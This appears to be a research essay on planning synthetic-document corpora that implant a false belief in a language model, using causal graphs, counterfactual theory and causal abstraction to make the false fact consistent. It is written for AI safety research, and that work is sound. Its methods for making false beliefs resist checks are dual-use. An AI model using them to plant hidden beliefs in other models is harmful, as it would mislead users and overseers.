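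A small change can still be the wrong one if existing pressures would undo it. Extinct's blog post *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* recounts a dispute about American railways. Robert Fogel calculated that the United States would have had only a slightly smaller national product in 1890 if it had never developed them. Jon Elster objected that nineteenth-century America would then have developed something equivalent, so an America with no such transport was implausible from the start. In the cake example, burnt cakes similarly push bakers back towards 350°F, so a good point of divergence has to remove that pressure.

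### Lewis and the small miracle

*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) gives the classic case for a late divergence. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this second line of reasoning back-tracking, because it infers a different past from a different present. He accepts that it can be correct in a context that invites it, but thinks we soon return to the ordinary way of supposing, in which the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcame his pride.

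For suppositions about a particular time, Lewis describes a procedure that fits most ordinary cases. We keep the past exactly as it was until shortly before that time, change only as much as the supposition requires, and then let events unfold by the actual laws of nature. The change needs a short transition, since a match lying a foot from the striking surface has to cross that distance before anyone can strike it. If the laws are deterministic, the exact past and the laws together permit only what actually happened, so the change must break a law. He calls this violation a small miracle and suggests that a few extra neurons firing in someone's brain would often be enough.

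Critics objected that small miracles could also prevent the consequences. Suppose President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. A world in which the signal fails in the wire is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, so a theory based on similarity seems to imply that there would have been no war. Lewis replies that the relevant similarity depends first on avoiding large and widespread violations of law, then on extending the region of history that matches ours perfectly, and then on avoiding even small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. Stopping the signal takes a second miracle and gains only an approximate resemblance, because Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button and he still remembers pressing it. Erasing every trace would restore a perfect match, but would take an enormous number of miracles. So the closest world is the one in which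 the war happens.

The same reasoning applies to a carelessly written corpus, where every consequence that the writer leaves unchanged without a reason is in effect another small miracle. If ovens run hotter in the documents but last as long as before, something must have stopped the extra heat from wearing them out.

A late divergence saves the corpus writer a lot of work, because documents about earlier periods can stay as they are and the writer can rely on almost anything known about the past. Unlimited back-tracking would lose this advantage. Lewis credits the philosopher Jonathan Bennett with observing that we know far too little to work out what a world would be like if its whole past had to change.

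The best-known technical objection is that Lewis's priorities don't reliably hold the past fixed. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that they fail in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes, such as frying an egg. If we very slightly alter the microscopic state of the kitchen some minutes after the egg went into the pan, and trace events backwards under the laws, the right alteration gives a past in which nobody ever cracked the egg. That past is bizarre, but after one small miracle this world matches ours perfectly for the rest of time. By Lewis's priorities, it may be as close to ours as the world in which the cook left the egg alone. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, offers further counterexamples.

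A corpus writer can avoid Elga's problem by adopting the procedure as a rule, without deriving it from similarity. Lewis considered this and found it too narrow as a general theory, partly because some suppositions, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, have no date. Slocum and colleagues implanted that same law as one of their egregious facts.

In the cake example, a small miracle could put 450°F into one cookbook or one influential baker's head. But a standard recommendation persists because thousands of bakers keep finding that it works. Keeping them all at 450°F for decades with heat-sensitive batter would take miracles in kitchens everywhere, and Lewis ranks such widespread violations of natural law as the worst kind.

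### Backtracking with the laws intact

The rival approach keeps the laws and lets the background conditions differ. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate it with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. If an intervention stops rifleman A from shooting, for example by jamming his rifle, the order and the signal remain, so B still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If every equation stays in force, however, A fails to shoot only if the captain gave no signal, which happens only if the court gave no order. B then doesn't shoot either, and the prisoner lives.

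A backtracking conditional, P_B(U* | U), makes this precise. It gives the probability of each imagined setting of the background factors, given the real setting, and would normally favour settings close to the real one. The calculation keeps only the pairs of real and imagined settings that fit both the evidence and the supposition, then predicts everything else from the unaltered equations.

In the cake model, the real bakers almost certainly have sensitive batter and recommend 350°F. There are two simple ways to reach 450°F without changing the model's equations. U_H could have been different, so that the batter tolerates heat and bakers have a good reason to use it, in which case 10% of cakes burn. Or U_T could have been below 0.02, so that bakers with sensitive batter used the hotter oven because of a fashion or a misprint. In that case 90% burn, just as if someone had set the temperature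 from outside. An intervention and a suitable accident can therefore lead to the same batter, temperature and burn rate, but only the accident gives the documents a fashion or misprint to explain.

Backtracking is attractive for a corpus because everything in the imagined world has the same kind of cause as in ours, so a sceptical reader who asks why something happened can always get an answer. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historians also reason this way. He says they explain the imagined event by changing background conditions, never by a miracle, and consider only conditions that were likely at the time.

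Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, defends backtracking on more general grounds. If determinism is true, then had you blinked once more than you did, either the distant past or the laws would have been different. Dorr thinks the past would have been different. Lewis had worried that small differences grow, so that a lawful world with one extra blink might have a wildly different history. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic theories, later states depend continuously on earlier ones. For any finite stretch of time, a world that starts close enough to the actual initial state will stay as close as we like to actual history. History would then differ all the way back, but only very slightly until shortly before the blink. The argument also needs one of these nearby worlds to contain the extra blink, which continuity alone doesn't guarantee.

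For a single dated event, the dispute between Lewis and Dorr makes almost no difference to the corpus. If molecules in 1700 had been in very slightly different positions, no document would mention it. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, finds the consequences of both views unacceptable. He argues that when we hold fixed whatever doesn't causally depend on your choice, it seems true that a different choice would neither have broken a law nor changed the initial conditions.

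The main weakness of backtracking is that it often leaves the answer open. The equations are consistent with either tolerant batter or a misprint, so the result depends on a judgement about which is closer to reality. At one extreme, von Kügelgen and colleagues allow a backtracking conditional that ignores the real world and draws the background factors afresh from P(U). For the cake, this is the same as conditioning and gives 0.34 again. Some suppositions have no solution. For example, if one variable is always an exact copy of another, no change in the background conditions can make them differ.

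Suppose X and Y always have the same value. X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or a third factor might cause both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that models like these, which assign the same values to X and Y in every background condition, give identical backtracking answers. A writer can therefore use backtracking to work out which facts are possible together, but the direction of the arrows between them doesn't affect the answer. A writer who only wants a coherent world needs to know which facts go together, but doesn't need a causal graph. They need the graph to work out what follows from a change at one point.

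### Choosing the point of divergence

A writer can combine these approaches by reasoning backwards from the target fact to a cause that would explain it, changing that cause by intervention, and then following the arrows forwards. In the cake example, this means setting H to 1 instead of setting T to 450. The model then gives a 90% chance that bakers recommend 450°F without further intervention, and cakes baked at that temperature burn only 10% of the time. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a formal version of this combination, in which each variable has a switch that determines whether its value comes from its equation or is set from outside.

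Going further back makes the corpus harder to plan, because an earlier cause usually has more effects. A new kind of wheat might also change bread, biscuits and pancakes, and the corpus would have to account for all of them, whereas a different way of mixing cake batter can leave bread as it is. The recipe that Slocum and colleagues implanted already contains frozen butter and boiling water, which a writer could use as the explanation, but the writer would have to invent a reason why they protect the crust. It seems best to choose the latest divergence that explains the target fact and removes whatever would push the world back to normal.

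Many dated events allow a late divergence by this standard, but few allow an instant one. For example, at least nine in every hundred voters would have had to change sides to reverse the result of the Kansas abortion referendum, so one neuron firing differently on polling day is not enough. The writer needs a transition of weeks or months, perhaps with a different campaign, and has to change the documents about that period as well.

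Supposing that gravity follows an inverse cube law requires changing the equations themselves, because such a law has no date and no cause within an ordinary causal graph. There may be no single best world in which it holds.

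## From a causal graph to a list of changes

Once a writer has chosen a point of divergence, the causal graph can help with the rest of the planning. The aim is a list of changes, meaning the observations that the corpus must state differently from the real world. One way to produce it has six steps:

1. Write down the variable behind the target fact, its real value and its alternative value (for the cake, 350°F and 450°F).
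2. Choose the point of divergence.
3. Mark every variable in the graph whose probability distribution could shift as a result.
4. Attach to each marked variable the records that report it, such as recipes, invoices, manuals and news stories.
5. Decide for each record whether to alter it, explain it away or leave it.
6. Allot documents to the changes.

The steps combine standard definitions from causal modelling and statistics, but they aren't an established technique. Current practice relies more on reading samples. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research advises generating about five documents, reading them for mistakes, revising the universe context and repeating. After the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in its synthetic data, Apollo also started adding an "anti-universe" to its prompts, a list of things that the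 documents must not contain. Reading samples is a good way to find errors in the text, but it is less good for finding a consequence that none of the samples mentions.

### Marking the variables

A slightly larger version of the cake graph shows how step 3 works. "Pancakes" stands for how quickly pancakes brown, and "oven build" for how sturdily manufacturers make ovens.

```
batter chemistry         -->  recommended temperature, baking time, burnt cakes, pancakes
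fuel price               -->  recommended temperature, heating bills
recommended temperature  -->  baking time, burnt cakes, oven wear, cookbooks
baking time              -->  burnt cakes
oven build               -->  oven wear
```

If the writer sets the recommended temperature by intervention, the only other variables that can change are its descendants, the ones reached by following arrows forwards from it. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, lists this among the basic properties of interventions, and it follows from the structural equations. Any other variable keeps its old equation, and none of the inputs to that equation are descendants either, so its value stays the same. Pearl contrasts interventions with what he calls the delta rule, common in earlier planning programs, which changes one fact and leaves all others alone. A writer who only replaces 350 with 450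 throughout a set of recipes is following the delta rule.

Conditioning can reach further, because evidence also runs from effects back to causes. To find out how far, a writer can use d-separation, a test that needs only the shape of the graph. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, define it as follows. A trail is a path between two variables that ignores the direction of the arrows. A variable on the trail is head-to-head if the arrows on both sides of it point towards it. Let L be a set of variables whose values we already know. A trail is active given L if

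- every head-to-head variable on it is in L or has a descendant in L, and
- every other variable along it is outside L.

L d-separates two variables if no trail between them is active. The second condition is the intuitive one. If two things are related only through a common cause, then once we know the cause, learning about one no longer helps us predict the other. Head-to-head variables work the opposite way, because two unrelated causes of the same effect become related once we know the effect, since ruling out one makes the other more likely.

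Suppose L is empty and we learn that bakers recommend 450°F. Active trails then lead back to batter chemistry and the fuel price, and from there to pancakes and heating bills. Only oven build stays separate from the temperature, because the single trail between them runs through oven wear, a head-to-head node (one where two arrows meet). The table compares this with two interventions.

| Variable | Set the temperature | Change the batter | Learn the temperature |
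|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended temperature | set | can shift | known |
| Baking time, burnt cakes, oven wear, cookbooks | can shift | can shift | can shift |
| Batter chemistry | same | set | can shift |
| Pancakes | same | can shift | can shift |
| Fuel price, heating bills | same | same | can shift |
| Oven build | same | same | same |

A writer who puts the divergence in the batter has to think about pancakes but can ignore the price of fuel.

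The marks can change as the plan develops. A writer might decide to leave all the real records of how long ovens last unchanged, because there are so many. Oven wear then belongs in L, which makes the trail to oven build active: if ovens run hotter and still last as long, manufacturers have probably made them sturdier. Leaving one thing unchanged can therefore add an item to the list, so the writer has to run the test again. This takes little effort, because Geiger and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds, in time proportional to the number of arrows, every variable that L fails to separate from the target.

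A mark means that a variable can shift, but some marked variables will hardly move. Geiger and colleagues prove that d-separation finds all the independence that the shape of a graph guarantees, so if a trail between two variables is active, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent. Meek (2013) proves in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* that almost every choice does. Exact cancellation between two routes has probability zero if one draws the probabilities from a smooth distribution, but near-cancellation can still happen. For example, the share of burnt cakes might stay about the same if bakers shorten the baking time enough.

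Some marked variables change in the same way however the writer imagines the original change came about. Pearl shows that setting a variable X has the same effect on another variable Y as learning X's value if X d-separates Y from X's causes. With temperature as X, oven wear and cookbooks meet this condition because batter and fuel affect them only through the temperature, but baking time and burnt cakes don't because they also depend directly on the batter. The writer can therefore plan the articles about worn-out ovens before deciding why bakers use more heat.

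### Why consistency rules are not enough

Collecting rules about what must go together, and repairing documents that break them, may be simpler than using arrows, but the rules probably don't contain enough information. AI planning researchers tried something similar when working out an action's indirect effects, which they call the ramification problem. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, argue that rules about which states are possible are not enough, and that a program needs causal laws as well.

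In one of their examples, a light is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. The first switch is down, the second is up, and the light is off. Someone then flips the first switch up. Two outcomes obey the rule without any unnecessary change. Either the light comes on, or the second switch drops by itself and the light stays off. Under causal laws, the switch positions determine the light and not the reverse, so only the first outcome is possible.

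McCain and Turner turn this into a definition. Let S be the state before the action, E its explicit effect and C the set of causal laws. Then S′ is a possible next state if

```
S′ = { f : f follows from (S ∩ S′) ∪ E by logic and the laws in C }
```

S ∩ S′ contains the facts that the two states share. Every fact in the new state must therefore either have been true already or follow from the action, the unchanged facts and the causal laws. The second switch can't drop, because none of these would make it drop.

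The sample conversation in which cakes spend 45 minutes at 450°F has the same ambiguity. An editor can remove the contradiction by shortening the baking time, burning the cakes or changing the chemistry of flour. The right repair depends on what causes what and on where the writer has put the divergence.

The definition can also show that a supposition doesn't work. Suppose that being dead causes a person not to walk, and that an action's explicit effect is to make a dead man walk. The rule "whoever walks is alive" would bring him back to life, but under the causal law there is no next state, so the action is impossible. A result like this gives a corpus writer a reason to move the divergence earlier. For example, if bakers keep only settings that give good cakes, and the batter can't stand 450°F, no state follows from simply setting the oven to 450°F. McCain and Turner's laws are all-or-nothing,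 however, so they can show that oven wear changes but not by how much.

Some knowledge editing methods already extend an edit to related facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) does this with logical rules, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) mentions others that use knowledge graphs or associations in the model's memory. This is similar to making a list of changes, but rules without a causal direction could go wrong in the same way as the rule about the switches.

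### From variables to records

The variable "oven wear" appears in the training data only indirectly, through repair invoices, warranty terms and complaints on forums. In step 4, the writer therefore lists the records that each marked variable would leave behind.

*OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) automates this for an imaginary company. A conventional program simulates the company day by day and logs every event, and a language model only puts the logged facts into words. Fifteen kinds of record draw on the same log, so one engineering failure can appear in a chat thread, a repair ticket, a report on the causes and a credit on a customer's invoice. Over ten simulated incidents, the text scored 0.46 higher for agreement with the log, on a scale from 0 to 1, than text from a chain of language model calls. In the chain, once the model had invented a detail, later documents repeated it.

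Flynt also treats the absence of a record as a fact. If a simulated customer has no reason to write, there is no email, and the correct answer to a question about that email is that it doesn't exist. A list of changes likewise needs to include records that exist in our world but would be missing from the counterfactual one. If 450°F had always been standard, nobody would publish an article announcing it as a surprise, but the documents of Slocum and colleagues often present it that way.

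The writer can't remove what the model read in pretraining. If real records contradict the target fact, the writer can only add different records to the corpus or give a reason to discount the real ones, and there are usually too many real ones to address individually.

### Which records to deal with first

A record matters more the harder it is to square with the target fact. The statistician I. J. Good gives a way to measure this. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight of a piece of evidence as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. Let F be the hypothesis that the target fact holds, R the hypothesis that the real value holds, and r₁ to rₙ the records that the writer leaves unaltered. Then

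```
log odds(F given r₁ ... rₙ) = log odds(F) + Σ log [ P(rᵢ given F) / P(rᵢ given R) ]
```

provided that the records are independent of one another given F, and also given R. With logarithms to base 10, the unit is the ban, a name that Alan Turing proposed during his wartime codebreaking. One ban corresponds to a factor of ten.

Suppose training has brought a model to odds of 100 to 1 in favour of 450°F, or +2 bans. Three real records remain: a cookbook, an oven manual and a supermarket recipe card. All three give 350°F, and each is ten times more likely to do so if 350°F is the real standard, so each contributes −1 ban. The total is 2 − 3 = −1, or odds of 10 to 1 against the target fact.

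The sum is wrong if the figures in the manual and the card were copied from the cookbook. Exact copies add no evidence once we know what the cookbook prints, so the three records together contribute only −1 ban, and the target fact is still favored 10 to 1. In an intermediate case, the manual and the card each have an even chance of being a copy. Suppose a record with its own source prints 350°F with probability 0.9 in the real world and 0.09 in the false one. If the cookbook prints 350°F, the manual and the card each print it with probability 0.95 in the real world (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) and 0.545 in the false one. The likelihood ratio for each then falls from 10 to about 1.7.

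| The manual and the card | Weight of all three records | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| have their own sources | −3 bans | 10 to 1 against 450°F |
| each have an even chance of being a copy | about −1.5 bans | about 3 to 1 for 450°F |
| both copy the cookbook | −1 ban | 10 to 1 for 450°F |

The causal graph can show where this will happen. If the cookbook has arrows to the manual and the card, conditioning on the cookbook d-separates the two copies, but conditioning on the temperature alone doesn't. A shared source also lets the writer account for all its copies at once by changing the source.

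Good adds that the independence condition usually requires hypotheses that fix the probabilities completely. "Bakers recommend 450°F" is too vague to do this, because it covers worlds with heat-tolerant batter and worlds without it. Records of baking times and records of burnt cakes would vary together across those worlds, so it is better to choose the point of divergence before ranking the records.

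The three options in step 5 are easier to compare once each record has a weight. Altering a record means writing a version that fits the false world. Explaining it away means giving a reason why the record would look the same even if the target fact were true, which brings its likelihood ratio closer to 1. For example, the corpus might mention that thermostats in older ovens read a hundred degrees low, so cooks who set the dial to 350°F were really baking at 450°F. The explanation's other consequences need checking too, in this case for every roast and loaf from the same ovens. If each record needs a separate explanation, the divergence is probably in the wrong place.

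Records with a weight near zero can stay. Good describes a tenth of a ban, a factor of about 5/4, as roughly the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive, so there's little point in estimating more finely. But small weights add up, and thirty independent records of a tenth of a ban each have the same total weight as the three records in the example. All these figures are guesses about an ideal reasoner. We can use them to order the list, but not to predict what a language model will output.

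### Allotting and checking the documents

The usual recipe gives every key fact an equal share of the plan. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) took 11 key facts from a universe context, generated 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, and then wrote one to ten documents for each idea. That allows 3,000 ideas per key fact, whether the fact is central or minor. A consequence that isn't among the key facts appears only if one of the ideas happens to touch on it.

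Filtering may make such consequences rarer still. Sutradhar and Roger keep between 200 and 500 documents per fact after filtering for coherence and relevance to the topic. A warranty claim for a worn-out oven could easily fail such a filter if it never mentions cakes, even though a list of changes would call for it.

A writer could treat each change on the list as a key fact and write more documents for those that must offset heavier evidence. Whether the number of documents should rise in proportion to that weight is unknown. Apollo's experience suggests that consequences need documents of their own. Its researchers found that models could recall an implanted fact when asked but often failed to use it in a task. In their example, documents about European regulators preferring defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites a TypeScript program. Documents about what those regulators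 require of TypeScript programs work better, and in some experiments matching documents to the task in this way greatly improved recall. The researchers suspect the problem mostly affects smaller models.

The writing model also has to follow the list, which is hard when the list contradicts what it learned in training. *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws values from a structural causal model, has a language model write a document around them, and then extracts the values from the text to check that they match. In one test, on a network of 37 variables describing intensive care patients, Llama 3.1 70B correctly reproduced 82% of the typical combinations of values on the first attempt but only 18% of the unusual ones. It tended to replace unusual values with more ordinary ones. When the system pointed out each mismatch and asked the model to try again,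 the success rate for unusual combinations rose to 88% within ten rounds.

This is relevant to SDF because a false target fact is unusual by design. Cheng and colleagues also warn against discarding the documents that fail. The failures are concentrated among the unusual cases, so discarding them removes the material the plan was meant to supply. A corpus writer could use the same loop of extraction and correction, with the list of changes as the answer key. The loop would catch a document that gives the wrong baking time only if baking time is on the list.

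### When would a graph be enough?

The procedure could be useful even if it often misses things, as long as it misses fewer than a writer working without a graph. The stronger claim, that a corpus planned in this way produces a belief that survives every consistency check, needs five premises:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The alternative value is well defined. | "Gravity follows another law" describes many different worlds, with different orbits. |
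| The graph contains every route that a check can take. | People can also find a clash through logic, definitions or analogy, and nobody can list every variable. |
| Documents map onto the graph's variables. | One sentence can report several variables at once, or hint at one without naming it. |
| Training moves the model's beliefs as the documents say. | The model may learn the sentences without their consequences, or apply them too widely. |
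| The new documents outweigh the real evidence left in the model. | The model has read far more about cakes at 350°F than any corpus can contain. |

The first two premises make the list of changes complete, and the third means the writer can express it in text. The fourth is that the model learns what the text conveys, and the fifth is that nothing it learned earlier overrides this. The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. Improving the graph would help with the second and perhaps the third, but would do little for the last two.

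### The nearest working systems

The third premise is the easiest to test without training a model, and *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) comes close to testing it. The benchmark measures whether language models can carry a changed fact through a scientific manuscript. A program generates a manuscript from a graph of facts and records which sentences depend on which fact. A language model then rewrites the sentences in more natural prose. Each test changes one fact, and the graph determines which sentences state that fact directly, which others have to change with it, and which must stay the same.

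In one manuscript, the size of a dataset drops from 215 documents to 80. A search for the old number finds the sentences that contain it, but misses descriptions such as "medium-scale" and "neither tiny nor sprawling", which no longer fit the dataset.

The editing systems handled repeated numbers and standard labels almost perfectly. On the harder sentences, which only imply the old value, the five systems that Kruthof tested made between 14.8% and 70.5% of the necessary updates, and simple find-and-replace made none. The five systems were given the whole manuscript and the exact fact that had changed. Whoever writes a universe context also knows which fact changes, but can't look through the whole text, because the sentences that would have to change are scattered through the model's training data.

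One result counts against planning. When the best system, a Claude Opus model, had to write a short plan before revising, its score on the hard sentences fell from 70.5% to 55.5%. Of the 192 loosely worded sentences it had updated correctly without a plan, it got 74 wrong with one. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have left out sentences that needed changing, made the model too cautious or taken up too much of its context, but doesn't decide between these explanations. If the plan did leave out sentences, a corpus writer could mistake an incomplete list of changes for a complete one. But the model wrote its plan without seeing the graph of facts, so the result is weak evidence about plans made from a good graph.

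An explicit graph did help in a similar task. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg et al., 2026) had a language model map the dependencies within a document, such as a paragraph's reliance on an earlier definition, and used the map to choose what an editing model should read before each change. Across six models, the share of consistent edits was 76%, up from 56% when the editing model was given the full document. These dependencies linked parts of a text rather than causes and effects, and the language model could find them by reading because the document already existed.

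None of these systems trains a model to believe anything. Searches in early December 2026 found no study that derives an SDF corpus from a causal graph and compares it with one from an ordinary universe context. Sutradhar and Roger's work, published in November, still uses the pipeline that Wang, Griffin and colleagues described in 2025.

A fair comparison would need at least three corpora about the same target fact, equal in size and written by the same model. The first would come from an ordinary universe context and the second from a causal graph. The third would come from consequences that the writer brainstormed, without a graph, for as long as the graph took to make. Without this third corpus, any improvement from the graph might be due to the extra thought rather than the arrows. People who hadn't seen the graph would have to write the test questions, because questions taken from the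 graph would cover only the consequences it already contains.

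## How coarse the graph may be: causal abstraction

The larger cake graph has ten variables, but none for the thermostat, the air inside the oven or the baker who turns the dial. Any graph a person can draw leaves out almost everything, so a corpus writer needs to know what can be left out without making the graph wrong about interventions. Causal abstraction is the theory that addresses this. It studies mappings from a detailed causal model to a coarser one under which interventions on the two models have matching effects.

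The easiest way to simplify a model is to drop variables. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) proves that dropping a variable doesn't change the model's predictions about the others if the variable has no effects in the model. In a model without loops, the same is true of any variable that nobody intervenes on. So if nobody intervenes on the thermostat, a writer can leave it out and draw an arrow straight from the dial to the cake. But if the writer later explains away old recipes by saying that thermostats read a hundred degrees low, that is an intervention on the thermostat, and the writer has to put it back in the graph.

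This guarantee covers only the variables that remain. Removing oven wear from the cake graph leaves the answers about baking times correct, because oven wear affects nothing else in the graph, but questions about maintenance budgets now fall outside it. A simplified model can meet the mathematical standard and still leave the writer with an incomplete list of changes.

### Two routes to the same answer

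Merging several variables into one is riskier than dropping them. Rubenstein and colleagues define when it works. Take a detailed model L and a coarse model H, each with a set of allowed interventions. A map τ turns every state of L into a state of H, and a map ω turns every allowed intervention on L into one on H. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

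```
τ( distribution of L under do(i) )  =  distribution of H under do( ω(i) )
```

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model, work out the consequences and then coarsen them. On the right, we coarsen the intervention first and work out the consequences in the coarse model. Both routes have to give the same probabilities.

The map ω must also reach every allowed coarse intervention and preserve order, so that if one intervention does everything another does and more, the same is true of their coarse versions. Without the order condition, a detailed system with no intervention could correspond to a coarse system in which an intervention has fixed a variable.

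For a small example with invented numbers, suppose a bakery has two ovens and pays two maintenance bills a year, one for parts and one for labour. Each degree above 350°F on oven A adds $1.50 to the parts bill and $0.50 to the labour bill. Each degree on oven B adds $0.50 and $1.50. The coarse model has only two variables, the average oven temperature and the average bill. An allowed intervention sets both ovens at once, and ω turns it into setting their average. The table shows three ways to raise the average temperature by 100 degrees:

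| Intervention | Added to parts bill | Added to labour bill | Added to average bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ovens up 100° | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Oven A up 200° | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Oven B up 200° | $100 | $300 | $200 |

The coarse model needs only one equation, which adds $2 to the average bill for each degree the average temperature rises. It gives $200 in every row, so both routes agree. They agree because a degree costs $2 in total on either oven, which is a case of a theorem that Rubenstein and colleagues prove about averages in linear models. Suppose instead that oven B were older and each degree on it added $1 for parts and $3 for labour. Heating B alone would then add $400 to the average bill, while heating A alone would still add $200, so no equation for the averages could give both answers.

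Even when the costs are equal, the coarse model doesn't determine whether the parts bill rises by $100 or $300, so a writer who wants to include a parts invoice in the corpus needs the detailed model.

Whether a coarse model is exact depends on the allowed interventions as well as the equations. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes a vote among 99 people in three groups of 33. The campaign can air one or both of two advertisements, and members of the same group are equally likely to be persuaded. A coarse model with the advertisements, the three group totals and the winner is exact if airing advertisements is the only allowed intervention. But making voter number 3 vote yes has no clear counterpart in the coarse model, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters. A corpus about the Kansas referendum could use a model like this if the point of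 divergence is a different campaign, but not if it is one voter changing their mind.

### When agreement is too easy

Beckers and Halpern show that exact transformation is too loose a standard. Two models of entirely different things can be exact transformations of each other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one possible setting of its background factors. This can happen because fewer predictions have to match when a model allows fewer interventions.

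In another of their examples, X₁ causes X₂ in one model and the two variables are unrelated in the other. The second model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, even though only the first has an arrow from X₁ to X₂.

A corpus writer is in a similar position, because a corpus usually involves a single intervention, at the point of divergence. A graph could predict the results of that intervention correctly and still have several arrows wrong. The errors would show up when a consistency check involves a second change within the false world, such as a baker there turning the oven down to 350°F. Control software for a smart oven has to handle that case, so the graph should be right about the interventions users are likely to ask about as well as the one in the corpus.

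Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in four steps:

| Definition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | The models can be made to agree whatever the probabilities of the detailed background factors |
| τ-abstraction | τ reaches every coarse state and determines which interventions correspond |
| Strong τ-abstraction | Every possible coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart |
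| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables |

In a τ-abstraction, τ determines ω, so no one can choose ω to hide a difference. A detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if τ maps the states that the detailed intervention leaves possible onto exactly those that the coarse one leaves possible.

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice, and it is close to what a writer does when merging dials, burners and hot air into "oven temperature". *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) requires that no causal path leaves a group of merged variables and returns to it. In the cake graph, the recommended temperature affects baking time, which affects burnt cakes. If a writer merged the temperature and the burnt cakes into one variable for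 how harsh the baking is, baking time would be both its effect and its cause.

### Total cholesterol and hotter ovens

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a medical example of a merged variable that fails, in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. The merged variable, total cholesterol, is low if both are low, high if both are high and medium otherwise.

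| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor wants to know how setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium would affect the risk of heart disease. The risk is 0.1 if the treatment raises HDL and keeps LDL low, and 0.8 if it raises LDL and keeps HDL low. In this example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 0.48. Setting total cholesterol to medium could therefore greatly reduce the risk or greatly increase it. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate is about 0.61, which is the wrong prediction for either treatment.

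Rubenstein and colleagues report that studies that changed total cholesterol through different diets reached opposite conclusions about its effect. A randomised trial doesn't solve the problem. Spirtes and Scheines point out that it would produce a single number that depends on the diet used, and nothing in the results would reveal that dependence. They consider it more honest to report the whole range of possible effects, to average over the possible treatments using explicit probabilities, or to say that the question has no answer yet.

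"Ovens run hotter" is ambiguous in the same way. Bakers might turn up the dial on the ovens they already own, or manufacturers might introduce a new heat source. The air around the cake could be equally hot in both cases, but the records would differ:

| Record | Bakers turn up the dial | Manufacturers change the heat source |
|---|---|---|
| Baking times | Shorter | Shorter |
| Reports about ovens built before the change | They run hotter too | They run as before |
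| Spare-parts catalogues | The same parts, with more orders | New parts |
| Trade magazines | Advice on technique | Product launches and reviews |

If the universe context specifies only that ovens run hotter, the writing model may attribute the heat to a new dial setting in one document and a new heating element in the next. Each document would make sense alone, but together they would be inconsistent about why ovens run hotter.

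The ambiguity affects only some records. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a 0.3 chance of heart disease. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on a second disease is still ambiguous, because 90% of people with high HDL get that disease and only 20% of people with low HDL do. Oven temperature is likewise precise enough for baking times but too coarse for parts catalogues. A writer can therefore go through the list of changes and check, for each record, whether two ways of making the same coarse change would alter it differently. If so, the writer has to split the variable or state in the universe context how the change happened. The writer can choose the heat source, whereas the doctor has to find out what a diet does to each kind of cholesterol.

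### Keeping a variable that loses information

Total cholesterol violates what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition, which allows two detailed values to share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects at the coarse model's level of detail. They note that the condition is hard to check without knowing the true detailed model and often fails when people simplify data, so they extend abstraction to cases where it fails.

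In their example, two companies sell health insurance. An expensive plan pays 90% of claims, one cheap plan also pays 90%, and another cheap plan pays 10%. The better cheap plan makes up 80% of the cheap plans sold by the first company and 20% of those sold by the second. An analyst who records only "cheap" and "expensive" can't determine the effect of setting the plan to cheap, because that could mean either cheap plan. Xia and Bareinboim treat the coarse intervention as a random draw between the two detailed ones, using each plan's usual probability given its causes. Setting the plan to cheap then gives a claim a 74% chance of being paid at the first company (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a 26% chance at the second.

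This repair adds an arrow from company to claim. In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company also indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. In general, when a variable loses relevant information, its causes need direct arrows to its effects, and its effects may stay correlated with each other even after we fix its coarse value. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a graph with these additions captures all the constraints on the coarse variables.

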